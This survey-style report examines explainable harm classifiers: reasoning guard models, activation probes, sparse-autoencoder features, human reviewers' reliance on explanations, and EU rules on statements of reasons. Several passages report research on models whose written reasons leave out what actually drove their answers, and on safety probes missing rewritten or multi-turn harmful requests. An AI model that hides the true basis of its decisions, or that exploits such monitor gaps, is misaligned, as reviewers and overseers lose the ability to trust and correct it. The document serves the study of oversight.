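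Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of explanations does not show that they are causally faithful. A direct test would be to replace the hidden states with those from another interaction and check whether the label and the explanation change together.

### Whether the reason determines the label

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested the reason-first design more directly by training the same 1.24-billion-parameter model in two ways on GuardReasoner's corpus. The version trained to write the reason and then the label had an F1 score of 81.35, compared with 81.42 for the version trained to write only the label. LeanGuard, a fine-tuned text classifier with 395 million parameters and no written reasons, scored 82.90, while the smallest GuardReasoner scored 82.05.

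Na then tested how much the reasons affected individual decisions. When he had a reasoning guard write new reasons for the same inputs and took a majority vote over the resulting labels, the label changed on 5.08% of inputs. He also trained a probe to predict the guard's verdict from its activations at the point where it gives the label, then applied the probe to earlier points. The probe's average confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the end. Na concludes that the guard's verdict is effectively set before it writes the reason, and that the reason mostly justifies that verdict.

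These results are suggestive, but both have another explanation. A model that relied completely on its reasons would also give stable labels if it tended to write the same argument each time. The probe's average could stay flat even if confidence rose for some inputs and fell for others. The probe could also be detecting a harmful topic instead of a decision.

Editing the reason would be a stronger test. The tester could keep the tracker request, replace the reason with one arguing that the car belongs to the user, and see whether the label changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran similar tests on Anthropic's Claude models, cutting reasons short and inserting mistakes. The effect on the answers varied considerably by task, so a result from mathematics, for example, may not apply to moderation.

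Na also found that, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%, the reasoning guard had a recall of 10.1%, compared with 44.8% for LeanGuard. Once a model has written an argument that a message is harmful, the probability it gives to "unsafe" tends to be close to 1, so the score no longer separates clear cases from doubtful ones. At the 0.7% prevalence of hate on Twitter, precision would be about 7% for the reasoning guard and 24% for LeanGuard. The size of the gap may depend partly on how Na extracted the reasoning guard's score.

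### Whether training on reasons helps

A written reason that has no effect at run time may still have been useful in training. Liu and colleagues continued training GuardReasoner in several ways and compared the mean F1 scores, mostly from single runs:

| Further training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67 | 82.52 | 83.95 |
| Labels only | 81.50 | 82.98 | 82.95 |
| Written reasons and labels | 82.04 | 82.78 | 83.61 |
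| Hidden reasoning from the start | 82.18 | 84.03 | 83.97 |
| Hidden reasoning, introduced in stages | 82.69 | 84.41 | 85.02 |

Training with written reasons scored 0.54 points higher than training with labels alone at 1B and 0.66 points higher at 8B, but 0.20 points lower at 3B. This fits Na's finding that the difference is small.

The last two rows are more informative. Both versions end up reasoning without text, but only the staged version is given written reasons during this further training, while it learns to do without them. The staged version scored 0.38 to 1.05 points higher than the other. The reasons may have taught the model something it could use without writing anything, though the gradual change of task could also have helped. All five versions had learned from written reasons when GuardReasoner was first trained, so the table can't show how a model without any such training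 would have done.

### Whether the label follows from the reason

Sometimes a guard model's reason and label plainly conflict. The model might write that a message asks for help with stalking and then label it safe. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) call this under-enforcement in *ConsisGuard*. In over-enforcement, the reason supports allowing the message but the model labels it unsafe.

They use a language model to judge two things: whether the reason applies the policy correctly to the message (policy grounding, S_pg) and whether the label follows from the reason (decision entailment, S_de). The overall consistency score is a weighted average:

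S = λ × S_pg + (1 − λ) × S_de

To train ConsisGuard, Wang and colleagues gave a teacher model the policy, a message and its correct label, and had it write a reason for the label. They kept only reasons with a high consistency score and trained ConsisGuard on them. They also identified the attention heads that contributed most to writing the reason and those that contributed most to choosing the label. They then trained ConsisGuard to preserve the relationship that the two groups have in consistent examples.

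Under-enforcement and over-enforcement both became less common. For requests, the 7B model's consistency rose from 8.02 before training to 9.39, although another table in the same paper gives 8.39 and 9.36. Its F1 was 81.58 on requests and 81.65 on responses, compared with 80.82 and 81.22 for the 8B GuardReasoner.

Higher consistency did not always come with higher accuracy. When the researchers used a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, consistency on requests was higher, at 9.65, but F1 was lower, at 80.69.

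Consistency checks are useful in an audit because they find contradictions without access to the model's internals. They are weaker evidence of faithfulness, meaning that the stated reason is what led to the label. The teacher model was given the correct label before it wrote each reason, and the guard was trained on those reasons. A guard that chose a label first and then wrote a reason to fit it would also get a high consistency score. Training the attention heads addresses the link between reason and label inside the model, but the score measures only whether the text is consistent.

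### Reasons that leave out the cause

A reason can also be consistent but incomplete. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested this on 12 open-weight reasoning models. One was gpt-oss-120b, the general model that OpenAI used to build the larger of the two gpt-oss-safeguard models. Young gave the models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints, such as a suggestion that a particular answer was correct. When a hint changed a model's answer, he checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

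Individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of such cases. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but in only 28.6% of their final answers. If the same holds for guard models, a platform that shows people only the final explanation could leave out the factor that decided the case, even when the model had written it down.

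These were exam questions. The measurements also depend on who judges the reasoning. In related work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three ways of classifying them gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

An auditor could adapt the experiment to moderation by taking harmless posts and adding a line saying that another moderator has already removed them. If the guard model starts flagging the posts but its reasons mention only their content, the reasons omit what changed the label. The same test with the name of an ethnic group or a dialect spelling would show whether the written reasons mention the shortcuts that classifiers are known to learn.

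## Classifiers that read a language model's internal activations

A probe computes a harm score directly from a language model's activations. The calculation is simple enough to check, but the activations have no obvious meaning. Unlike a guard model, a probe produces no written reason with its score, though a guard model's reason may leave out what determined its label.

### How a probe works

A language model updates the activations for each token layer by layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that many researchers use for such experiments, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token.

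A linear probe usually takes the activations h from a single layer at the last token of the user's message, by which point the model has processed the whole request. It computes the weighted sum w·h + b and converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with the same logistic formula as a fine-tuned text classifier. Unlike fine-tuning, training a probe leaves the language model unchanged and fits only w and b, which together are 4,097 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports that a few hundred labelled prompts can be enough to train one.

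Probes need little extra computation because they use activations that the model already computes to answer the user. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation needed for a language model to classify the same prompts, with comparable accuracy. However, inspecting a probe requires access to the activations, so outside auditors who can only send prompts to a commercial service cannot inspect its probes.

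### Accuracy on unfamiliar prompts

Researchers often measure probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random ranking has an AUC of 0.5. Unlike precision, AUC does not depend on how common harmful prompts are or on the score threshold for flagging them.

*When Benchmarks Lie*, a 2026 workshop paper from the security company Zenity, tests probes on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, using four language models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation but 0.912 when the test prompts came from a dataset left out of training. This means it misranked about one in 11 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, compared with one in 250 in cross-validation. On the other three models, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

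Random splits inflate these probes' measured performance because most of the datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe can predict the label by identifying the dataset. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations 89.1% of the time. However, the pooled AUC may overstate the drop in performance, because it compares scores from probes trained on different combinations of datasets, and those scores may not share a scale. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another.

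*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger drops in accuracy. Its probes were more than 98% accurate on random splits, but the paper describes drops of 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. Its detailed results show drops of 56 to 99 points on harmful prompts and 4 to 21 points on harmless ones, so the probes mostly failed by missing harm. One probe detected none of the prompts in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts.

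The variety of the training data probably explains much of the difference between the two papers. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful dataset and one harmless one, while the Zenity experiment used all the datasets except the one it was testing. For Llama-3.1-8B, recall on HarmBench and a similar collection, AdvBench, was:

| Harmful training data | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
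| ForbiddenQuestions only | 15.2% | 7.5% |
| BeaverTailsEval only | 41.7% | 29.0% |
| Many datasets (*When Benchmarks Lie*) | 90.8% | 42.8% |

The result in the last row is higher because the two test sets are similar. When neither was in the training data, combined accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

### What the probes had learned

Wang and colleagues ran several controlled tests to find out what their probes responded to. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on random splits. This shows that vocabulary was enough to separate the datasets, but not that the probes relied on it.

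In a more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased them, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% as harmless. The phrasing of the requests had evidently been a strong cue.

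Alarming words also caused false positives. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test suite that includes harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

Wang and colleagues regard these weaknesses as inherent to probing, because different layers and types of classifier gave similar results. But their training sets all paired harmful questions from one source with ordinary instructions from another. If phrasing separates the two, training does little to make the probe rely on anything else. The same language models were 96.5% to 100% accurate when the researchers asked them to classify the prompts, so the models could distinguish harmful requests even though the probes could not.

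Tsatsos removed some of these cues by training probes on XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts contain the same alarming words. He tested the probes on types of prompt left out of training. Across four base models, their AUC was 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, a separate set of prompts, the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. Better training data helped, but the appearance of harm still affected the scores. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions.

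How well a probe works also depends on where in the text it reads the activations. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared probes on 15 models using reworded prompts. Probes that read activations at the end of the user's message did about as well as text classifiers trained on the same examples. Probes that read them just before the model's reply detected more, catching 44% of harmful prompts, while the model refused 32% with the same number of false alarms. But these probes' scores closely followed the model's own decision to refuse. Such a probe can catch a request that the model nearly refused, but it is a poor independent check on one that the model is fully willing to answer.

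### Turning activations into named features

The weights of a linear probe are easy to list but hard to use as an explanation, because a single activation usually helps represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given token. It is a small neural network with two steps:

z = g(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

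The function g sets many of the values to zero, leaving the features z. The second step uses z to reconstruct the original activations. A common training penalty is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first part is small when the reconstruction is accurate, and the second is small when few features are active. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B in *When Benchmarks Lie* turns 4,096 activations into 131,072 features. On average, about 47 of these are active per token.

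The features start without names, so people or another language model look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and describe what they have in common. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes a tool for this. Users can read example passages, enter their own text to see whether it activates the feature, and see how the classifier's predicted probabilities vary with the feature's value.

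A linear probe trained on these features adds up their contributions, each a value times a weight, and a constant, then converts the total into a score. *When Benchmarks Lie* lists the ten largest contributions for one malicious prompt with a score of 0.896. They include:

| Feature name | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic role-play | 1.62 | 9.84 | 15.89 |
| Harmful AI responses | 0.77 | 17.55 | 13.44 |
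| Non-English text or encoding | 6.09 | 1.77 | 10.79 |
| Garbled characters | 1.18 | 1.92 | 2.27 |

The ten contributions add up to 59.7, but a score of 0.896 corresponds to a total of only about 2.15, so the constant and the unlisted features must have contributed about −57.5. The decision was fairly close, but someone who saw only the list would think the evidence was overwhelming. Even the smallest listed contribution, 2.27, is larger than the total, so setting any one of the ten features to zero would bring the score below the threshold of 0.5. The flag therefore depended on the "garbled characters" and "non-English text" features, although the prompt was in ordinary English.

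The names given to features may be wrong or too narrow. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) examines the features it used to change a model's behaviour and concludes that interpreting individual features as explanations is still quite difficult.

Readable features can also make a probe less accurate, depending on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUC on left-out datasets was 0.838 with readable features and 0.912 with raw activations. But on Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google, accuracy was 76.2% with readable features and 68.3% with raw activations.

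### Adjusting explanations for shortcuts

A named feature can still be a shortcut. To find such features, *When Benchmarks Lie* compares the weight of feature j in the full probe, wⱼ, with its weight when dataset i is left out of training, wⱼ(−i). The feature's retention score is the lowest ratio across all the datasets:

rⱼ = min over i of wⱼ(−i) / wⱼ

The paper limits retention to between 0 and 2. If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe and 0.2 when one dataset is left out, its retention is at most 0.1. The paper counts features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 28% were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure ranges from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

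A feature with low retention may still be related to harm. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama depended on Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to extract a password. Almost all the password prompts in the training data come from Mosscap, so a feature that correctly detected such attempts could lose most of its weight when that dataset was missing. Removing all 14 features lowered the average AUC on left-out datasets that mixed harmful and harmless prompts only from 0.867 to 0.866, so the paper does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap between cross-validation and the harder test.

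It does use retention to adjust the explanations, by multiplying each contribution by the feature's score:

adjusted contribution = zⱼ × wⱼ × rⱼ

Suppose feature A contributes 6 and has a retention of 0.1, while feature B contributes 3 and has a retention of 0.9. Multiplying each contribution by its retention gives 0.6 for A and 2.7 for B, so B now ranks first. In a test on 1,000 prompts, this adjustment changed the top 20 features for 98.1% of them. Features that left the top 20 had a mean retention of 0.265, compared with 0.990 for those that entered it. This mostly confirms that the formula works as designed. Nobody has yet tested whether people find the new rankings more useful.

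The adjusted explanation also no longer describes the classifier that made the decision. Suppose the constant in the example is −5 and no other features are active. The probe's total is 6 + 3 − 5 = 4, which gives a score of 0.98. Removing A would lower the score to 0.12 and the prompt would no longer be flagged, whereas removing B would lower it only to 0.73 and the prompt would still be flagged. The decision depended on A, but the adjusted explanation ranks B first. The adjusted contributions would give a total of −1.7 and a score of 0.15, so a probe that used them would not have flagged the prompt.

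The adjustment is still useful for judging how much of the evidence for a flag would hold up with different training data. But a person challenging the flag needs to know about A because it may be a shortcut. Showing each original contribution next to its retention score would serve both purposes. A developer who trusts the adjusted weights more could also put them into the classifier and retest it.

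*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) avoids the mismatch by selecting features before training the final classifier, which detects AI-written text rather than harm. A language model describes each feature after seeing ten documents, then uses the description to predict how strongly the feature responds to 50 documents. The researchers keep only features whose predicted and real values correlate at 0.7 or more, and train a linear classifier on those, so every reported contribution is one the classifier uses.

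The best version had an AUC of 0.953 on one unfamiliar test set, compared with 0.856 for an ordinary fine-tuned detector. It did slightly worse than that detector on data like the training data (0.969 against 0.998). The selection did not cause the improvement on unfamiliar data, since the same system without it scored 0.959. A well-described feature can still be a shortcut, so an auditor has to examine what the features mean as well as whether their names fit.

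### Probes in production

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their research informed probes now running in versions of Gemini available to users. They focused on harmful cybersecurity requests and trained most of their probes only on short prompts, although a real prompt can contain a harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code.

A plain linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of harmful long prompts, because a few high scores barely change the average. In an invented example, if 100 tokens score 8 and the other 900,000 score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The design that the researchers selected for further tests calculates weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. It missed 3% of the harmful long prompts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. Taking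 a maximum can cause false alarms, because a long prompt contains many chances for an accidental high score. One design built on the highest-scoring individual tokens missed no harmful long prompts but flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

No design was best on every kind of data. The selected probe missed 8.6% of harmful short prompts, 26% of conversations that became harmful over several turns, and 42% of requests rewritten to disguise their purpose. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one short prompt in 10,000 were harmful, only about 1.3% of the short prompts it flagged would be harmful.

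A probe therefore makes sense as a first filter. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sent the remaining prompts, about 8%, to a language model. The combination had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide. These results come from test sets, and the paper does not give error rates for the deployed system.

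The better designs are harder to explain than a linear probe. They pass the activations through a small neural network before scoring them, so an activation no longer has one fixed weight. A reviewer can use the highest-scoring window to find where to look in a long prompt, but not to determine what the probe detected there.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, improve probes by adding a short instruction after the user's message that asks the language model to classify the message. They read the model's activations at the end of the instruction, then remove the instruction before the model answers. On datasets left out of training, this raised average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, where probes already did well. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked nearly as well as "malicious"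 and "benign" on the first two models. The instructions also improved more complex probes, like those in the Gemini research, in 110 of 120 combinations of model, layer, probe and instruction.

Another approach restricts the information a probe can use. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) reduces a language model's activations to a few directions that distinguish harmful from harmless personas. Probes on these directions generalised better than probes on raw activations across ten datasets, but this was a research experiment and doesn't show how they perform in production.

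An auditor who has trained a probe on one model may be able to reuse it on that model's successor. Tsatsos applied each of his four probes unchanged to two models derived from the original, and AUC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. But even on the original models, a threshold that caught 90% of harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench, so an auditor would need newly labelled prompts to choose a new threshold.

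## What explanations do for human reviewers

Human reviewers usually have little time to decide whether to accept a flag or overturn it. In the experiments below, professional moderators spent about 18 seconds on a post and fraud analysts about a minute on a transaction.

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong flag, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Each has its own rate:

over-reliance rate = wrong flags accepted / all wrong flags

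under-reliance rate = correct flags overturned / all correct flags

An explanation that only makes reviewers more willing to accept flags leads them to reject fewer correct flags (less under-reliance) but accept more incorrect ones (more over-reliance). Whether this improves their accuracy depends on the classifier's precision, because a reviewer who accepts every flag is right only as often as the flags are.

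Speed and trust need separate measurements too. A reviewer can become faster by reading less, or feel surer without being right more often.

### Experiments with professionals

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, timed 25 professional moderators from Snapchat. Each moderator judged 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with the policy rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tagged passages. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the tags mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The explanations came from human annotations, and the researchers deliberately added errors. In each setting, 10% of the posts were harmless and another 10% were hateful posts paired with a wrong explanation.

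The tags saved an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%. The policy rule changed the average by 0.02 seconds, which is indistinguishable from zero. Nine moderators became significantly faster with tags and three became slower. All three had started with the tagged posts, when they were probably still getting used to the material.

Accuracy did not change significantly, even on the harmless posts and those with wrong explanations. Each of the 25 moderators saw 80 harmless posts in each setting, so a large rise in over-reliance would probably have shown up, though a small one might not. The researchers measured accuracy against crowdsourced labels, which a professional might reasonably disagree with. The simulated flags were also 90% correct, far better than a classifier is likely to achieve when harm is rare.

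*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) studied three professional fraud analysts who review payments to an online retailer. The retailer's classifier automatically approves low-scoring transactions and declines high-scoring ones. The analysts review the uncertain ones in between, about 15% of which are fraudulent. They can approve a transaction, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

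The analysts judged 500 past transactions in each of seven conditions. The explanations listed the six features with the largest attributions, calculated with LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for decision trees) or TreeInterpreter (another method for trees). Of the two placebo conditions, one listed random features and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an IP address.

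| Shown to the analysts | Seconds | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
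| With random features | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

The score made the analysts much faster. Adding real explanations slowed them down again, significantly for TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, and did not significantly improve any measure of correctness. Random features worked about as well. Yet the analysts said they were sure of their decision 27% to 36% of the time with real explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone.

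Accuracy is a poor guide because an analyst who approved every transaction would be right about 85% of the time, which is higher than any accuracy in the table. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured lost revenue. They set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the transaction's value and the cost of a wrongly declined payment at 0.8 times. The analysts lost 8.9% of the possible revenue with the score and 9.7% to 11.6% with explanations, but the difference was again not significant. Approving everything would lose about 13%, assuming fraudulent and legitimate transactions had the same average value.

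An earlier experiment with the same three analysts had suggested, by contrast, that explanations help. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) used a sample in which half of the transactions were fraudulent. Accuracy was 62.0% with the data alone, 51.0% with the score and 56.5% to 59.7% with explanations. The explanations therefore appeared to recover some of the accuracy lost with the score, though the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. At the real fraud rate, the score did not hurt the analysts' performance. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts expected fraud to be as rare as in their normal work, which would have hurt their performance on the artificial sample.

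Each study had only three participants, who saw the data alone first and the other conditions in later stages. Practice may therefore explain some of the differences.

Evidence on security analysts is thinner. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) reports that the style of explanation affected accuracy, trust and workload, but it used simulated tasks and few participants. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites research suggesting that explanations are most useful when they fit into the tools analysts already have. The fraud analysts similarly wanted explanations to rearrange the screen so that they didn't have to scan the whole transaction.

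### Experiments with crowd workers and ordinary users

People without professional training seem easier to sway. For *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023), Wang, Hee and colleagues recruited 2,400 people online to rate 100 tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). They had GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model, argue both that each tweet was hateful and that it was not, whatever its actual label.

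Tweets labelled non-hateful had an average rating of 3.16 without an explanation, 3.64 when people read an argument that the tweet was hateful, and 2.73 when they read an argument that it was not. For tweets labelled hateful, an argument that the tweet was not hateful lowered the average from 3.96 to 3.57. When people saw both arguments side by side, the averages were almost the same as without an explanation (3.14 for non-hateful tweets and 3.97 for hateful ones).

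The paper also reports that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets. A tweet counted as misclassified if the majority of three people who saw an explanation disagreed with the majority of three others who did not. This figure is harder to interpret because the original annotators had been split on half of the tweets, so some verdicts would probably have changed even without explanations.

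*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) is a larger test of whether explanations improve the decisions people make with an AI. Its 1,626 participants either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that participants would gain little by blindly following it.

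On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and the AI was 84% accurate. People reached 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when the words behind the answer were highlighted. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to help when the answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were easy to spot.

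Explanations have given better results on other tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment on detecting deceptive text and finds that all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. But people can improve at such a task just by accepting more of the AI's advice. Bansal and colleagues cite two studies of detecting fake hotel reviews, in which people were 51% and 55% accurate alone and about 74% accurate with the AI's help. The AI alone was about 87% accurate, so people would have done better by accepting all of its advice.

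Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested AI advice for people reporting illegal content. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report such content with an explanation of why it is illegal. In the study, 450 people in Germany reported posts on a mock social network and chose the provision of German law they thought each post broke. A third had no AI help, another third saw one suggested provision with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected. Each person with AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and deliberately wrong advice on another.

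| Type of help | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Median time when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a rationale | 86.7% | 46.0% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 236 seconds |

On these figures, a single suggestion is more accurate overall only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. The true break-even point could be quite different, because the gap between 86.7% and 82.0% was not statistically significant. The design also can't separate the effect of the counterarguments from the effect of having no provision selected in advance.

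The two-sided arguments didn't significantly improve people's written reasons. When the AI favoured an overly broad provision, 91.7% of the people with two-sided arguments chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those with a single suggestion, but that difference wasn't significant either.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that these results are mixed because an explanation helps only if it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI highlights a path, the person can follow it and see whether it hits a wall. Similarly, an explanation helps a reviewer only if using it to check a flag takes less effort than deciding the case from scratch.

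Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five tasks where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three people did just as well without explanations. The unsuccessful cases include toxicity detection with highlighted words and the fraud experiment by Jesus and colleagues. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification, and the results they sorted were already published.

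People also have to find checking worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand, and fell when people could earn a larger bonus for correct answers. A moderator with a quota presumably has an incentive to check less.

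Highlighted words only partly pass the test. They direct the reviewer to a passage, but the rest of the post may change its meaning. If a tool highlights "deserves to die" in "No [group] deserves to die", the mistaken flag looks correct until the reviewer notices the "No". Highlighting saves little time on a short post, which takes only seconds to read. Moderators in the Snapchat study stressed that they still had to read the posts for context. Highlighting could save far more time on a prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens.

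Tags are easier to check than plain highlights because each one identifies something specific, such as "immigrants" as the target. An odd highlight can also be useful, because a reviewer who sees "football" highlighted has good reason to suspect that the classifier relied on a shortcut, though the post may still be hateful for another reason.

A cited policy clause narrows what the reviewer has to decide, but the reviewer still has to find the evidence. In the study by Calabrese and colleagues, the clause saved experienced moderators no time, probably because they already know the rules. When asked afterwards, 80% of them said they had looked at it only when in doubt, and 12% said they had ignored it. It might help new moderators, but the study did not include any.

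A written argument can supply facts missing from the post. The Snapchat moderators named slang, unknown symbols and a lack of cultural context as common reasons for being unsure. If the argument explains a slang term and links to a source, the reviewer can check it quickly. But if the argument only makes the case for removal, she has to think of the counterarguments herself to test it, which is about as much work as judging the post from scratch. A written counterargument saves some of that work if she reads it. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the longest two-sided explanations averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 participants did not scroll to the end.

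Giving people the evidence without the AI's verdict may work better. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers checked factual claims written by an AI. On the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker was least confident, people were 71.3% accurate and the fact-checker was 60.5% accurate. Showing people the fact-checker's labels, explanations and confidence made them rely on it too much. Showing them only search results and quotations helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When people used this evidence to check the uncertain sentences and the fact-checker handled the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone.

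As the workers gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. It is also unclear how well the method would carry over to moderation, since a quotation can settle whether a claim is true but often not whether an insult breaks a rule.

### Overturning wrong flags

Human review protects people from a classifier's mistakes only if reviewers overturn its wrong flags. A raw overturn rate does not show whether they do. If q is the precision of the flags, u the under-reliance rate and v the over-reliance rate, then

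overturn rate = q × u + (1 − q) × (1 − v)

Perfect reviewers would overturn 5% of flags from a classifier with 95% precision and 89% of flags from one with 11% precision. An overturn rate of 5% could therefore mean that reviewers are checking flags very well or barely checking them, depending on the classifier's precision.

The fraud experiment allows a rough estimate of the separate rates, if every transaction sent to the analysts counts as a flag. When the analysts could see the score, they approved 80.8% of transactions. They declined only 12.0% of the legitimate ones, so over-reliance was low, but they caught only about half of the fraud. Explanations did not significantly change either rate.

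When a classifier's precision is poor, even low over-reliance leads to many mistakes. The earlier hate speech classifier flagged 630 hateful posts and 4,965 harmless ones. If moderators accepted every correct flag and 12% of the wrong ones, the platform would remove 596 harmless posts along with the 630 hateful ones.

An operator can measure over-reliance by adding posts that a separate panel has judged harmless to the review queue, with a flag and an explanation attached, and counting how many the reviewers clear. Running the same test without explanations, for comparison, would show whether the explanations help. The mix of harmful and harmless posts should match the real queue, since the fraud studies reached different conclusions at different fraud rates. The operator should also repeat the test, because explanations that help new reviewers may not help experienced ones.

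Reviewers can also make an initial decision before they see the classifier's label. Jain and colleagues cite research from 2021 in which requiring this reduced over-reliance. It takes longer because the reviewer has to judge every case from scratch, so an operator might reserve it for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as closing an account.

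## Reasons owed to the person affected

A person who has lost a post or a payment usually sees only the organisation's message, while a reviewer can read the policy, look at the whole case and ask a colleague. Three EU laws govern what that person must be told or can ask for. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers restrictions on online content and accounts, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions that use personal data, and the AI Act covers decisions made with certain high-risk systems.

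### The notice after a removal

Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to companies that store content for their users. A company may remove a post, show it to fewer people, stop payments for it or suspend the account. If it does so because the content is illegal or breaks its terms, it owes the user a statement of reasons, known as an SoR. The main exceptions are deceptive high-volume commercial content, such as spam, and users whose contact details the company doesn't have. The statement must include:

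- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and how long it lasts
- the facts and circumstances the company relied on
- whether the company used automated means to find the content or make the decision
- the law or contract term that the content breaks, and why it breaks it
- how the user can challenge the decision

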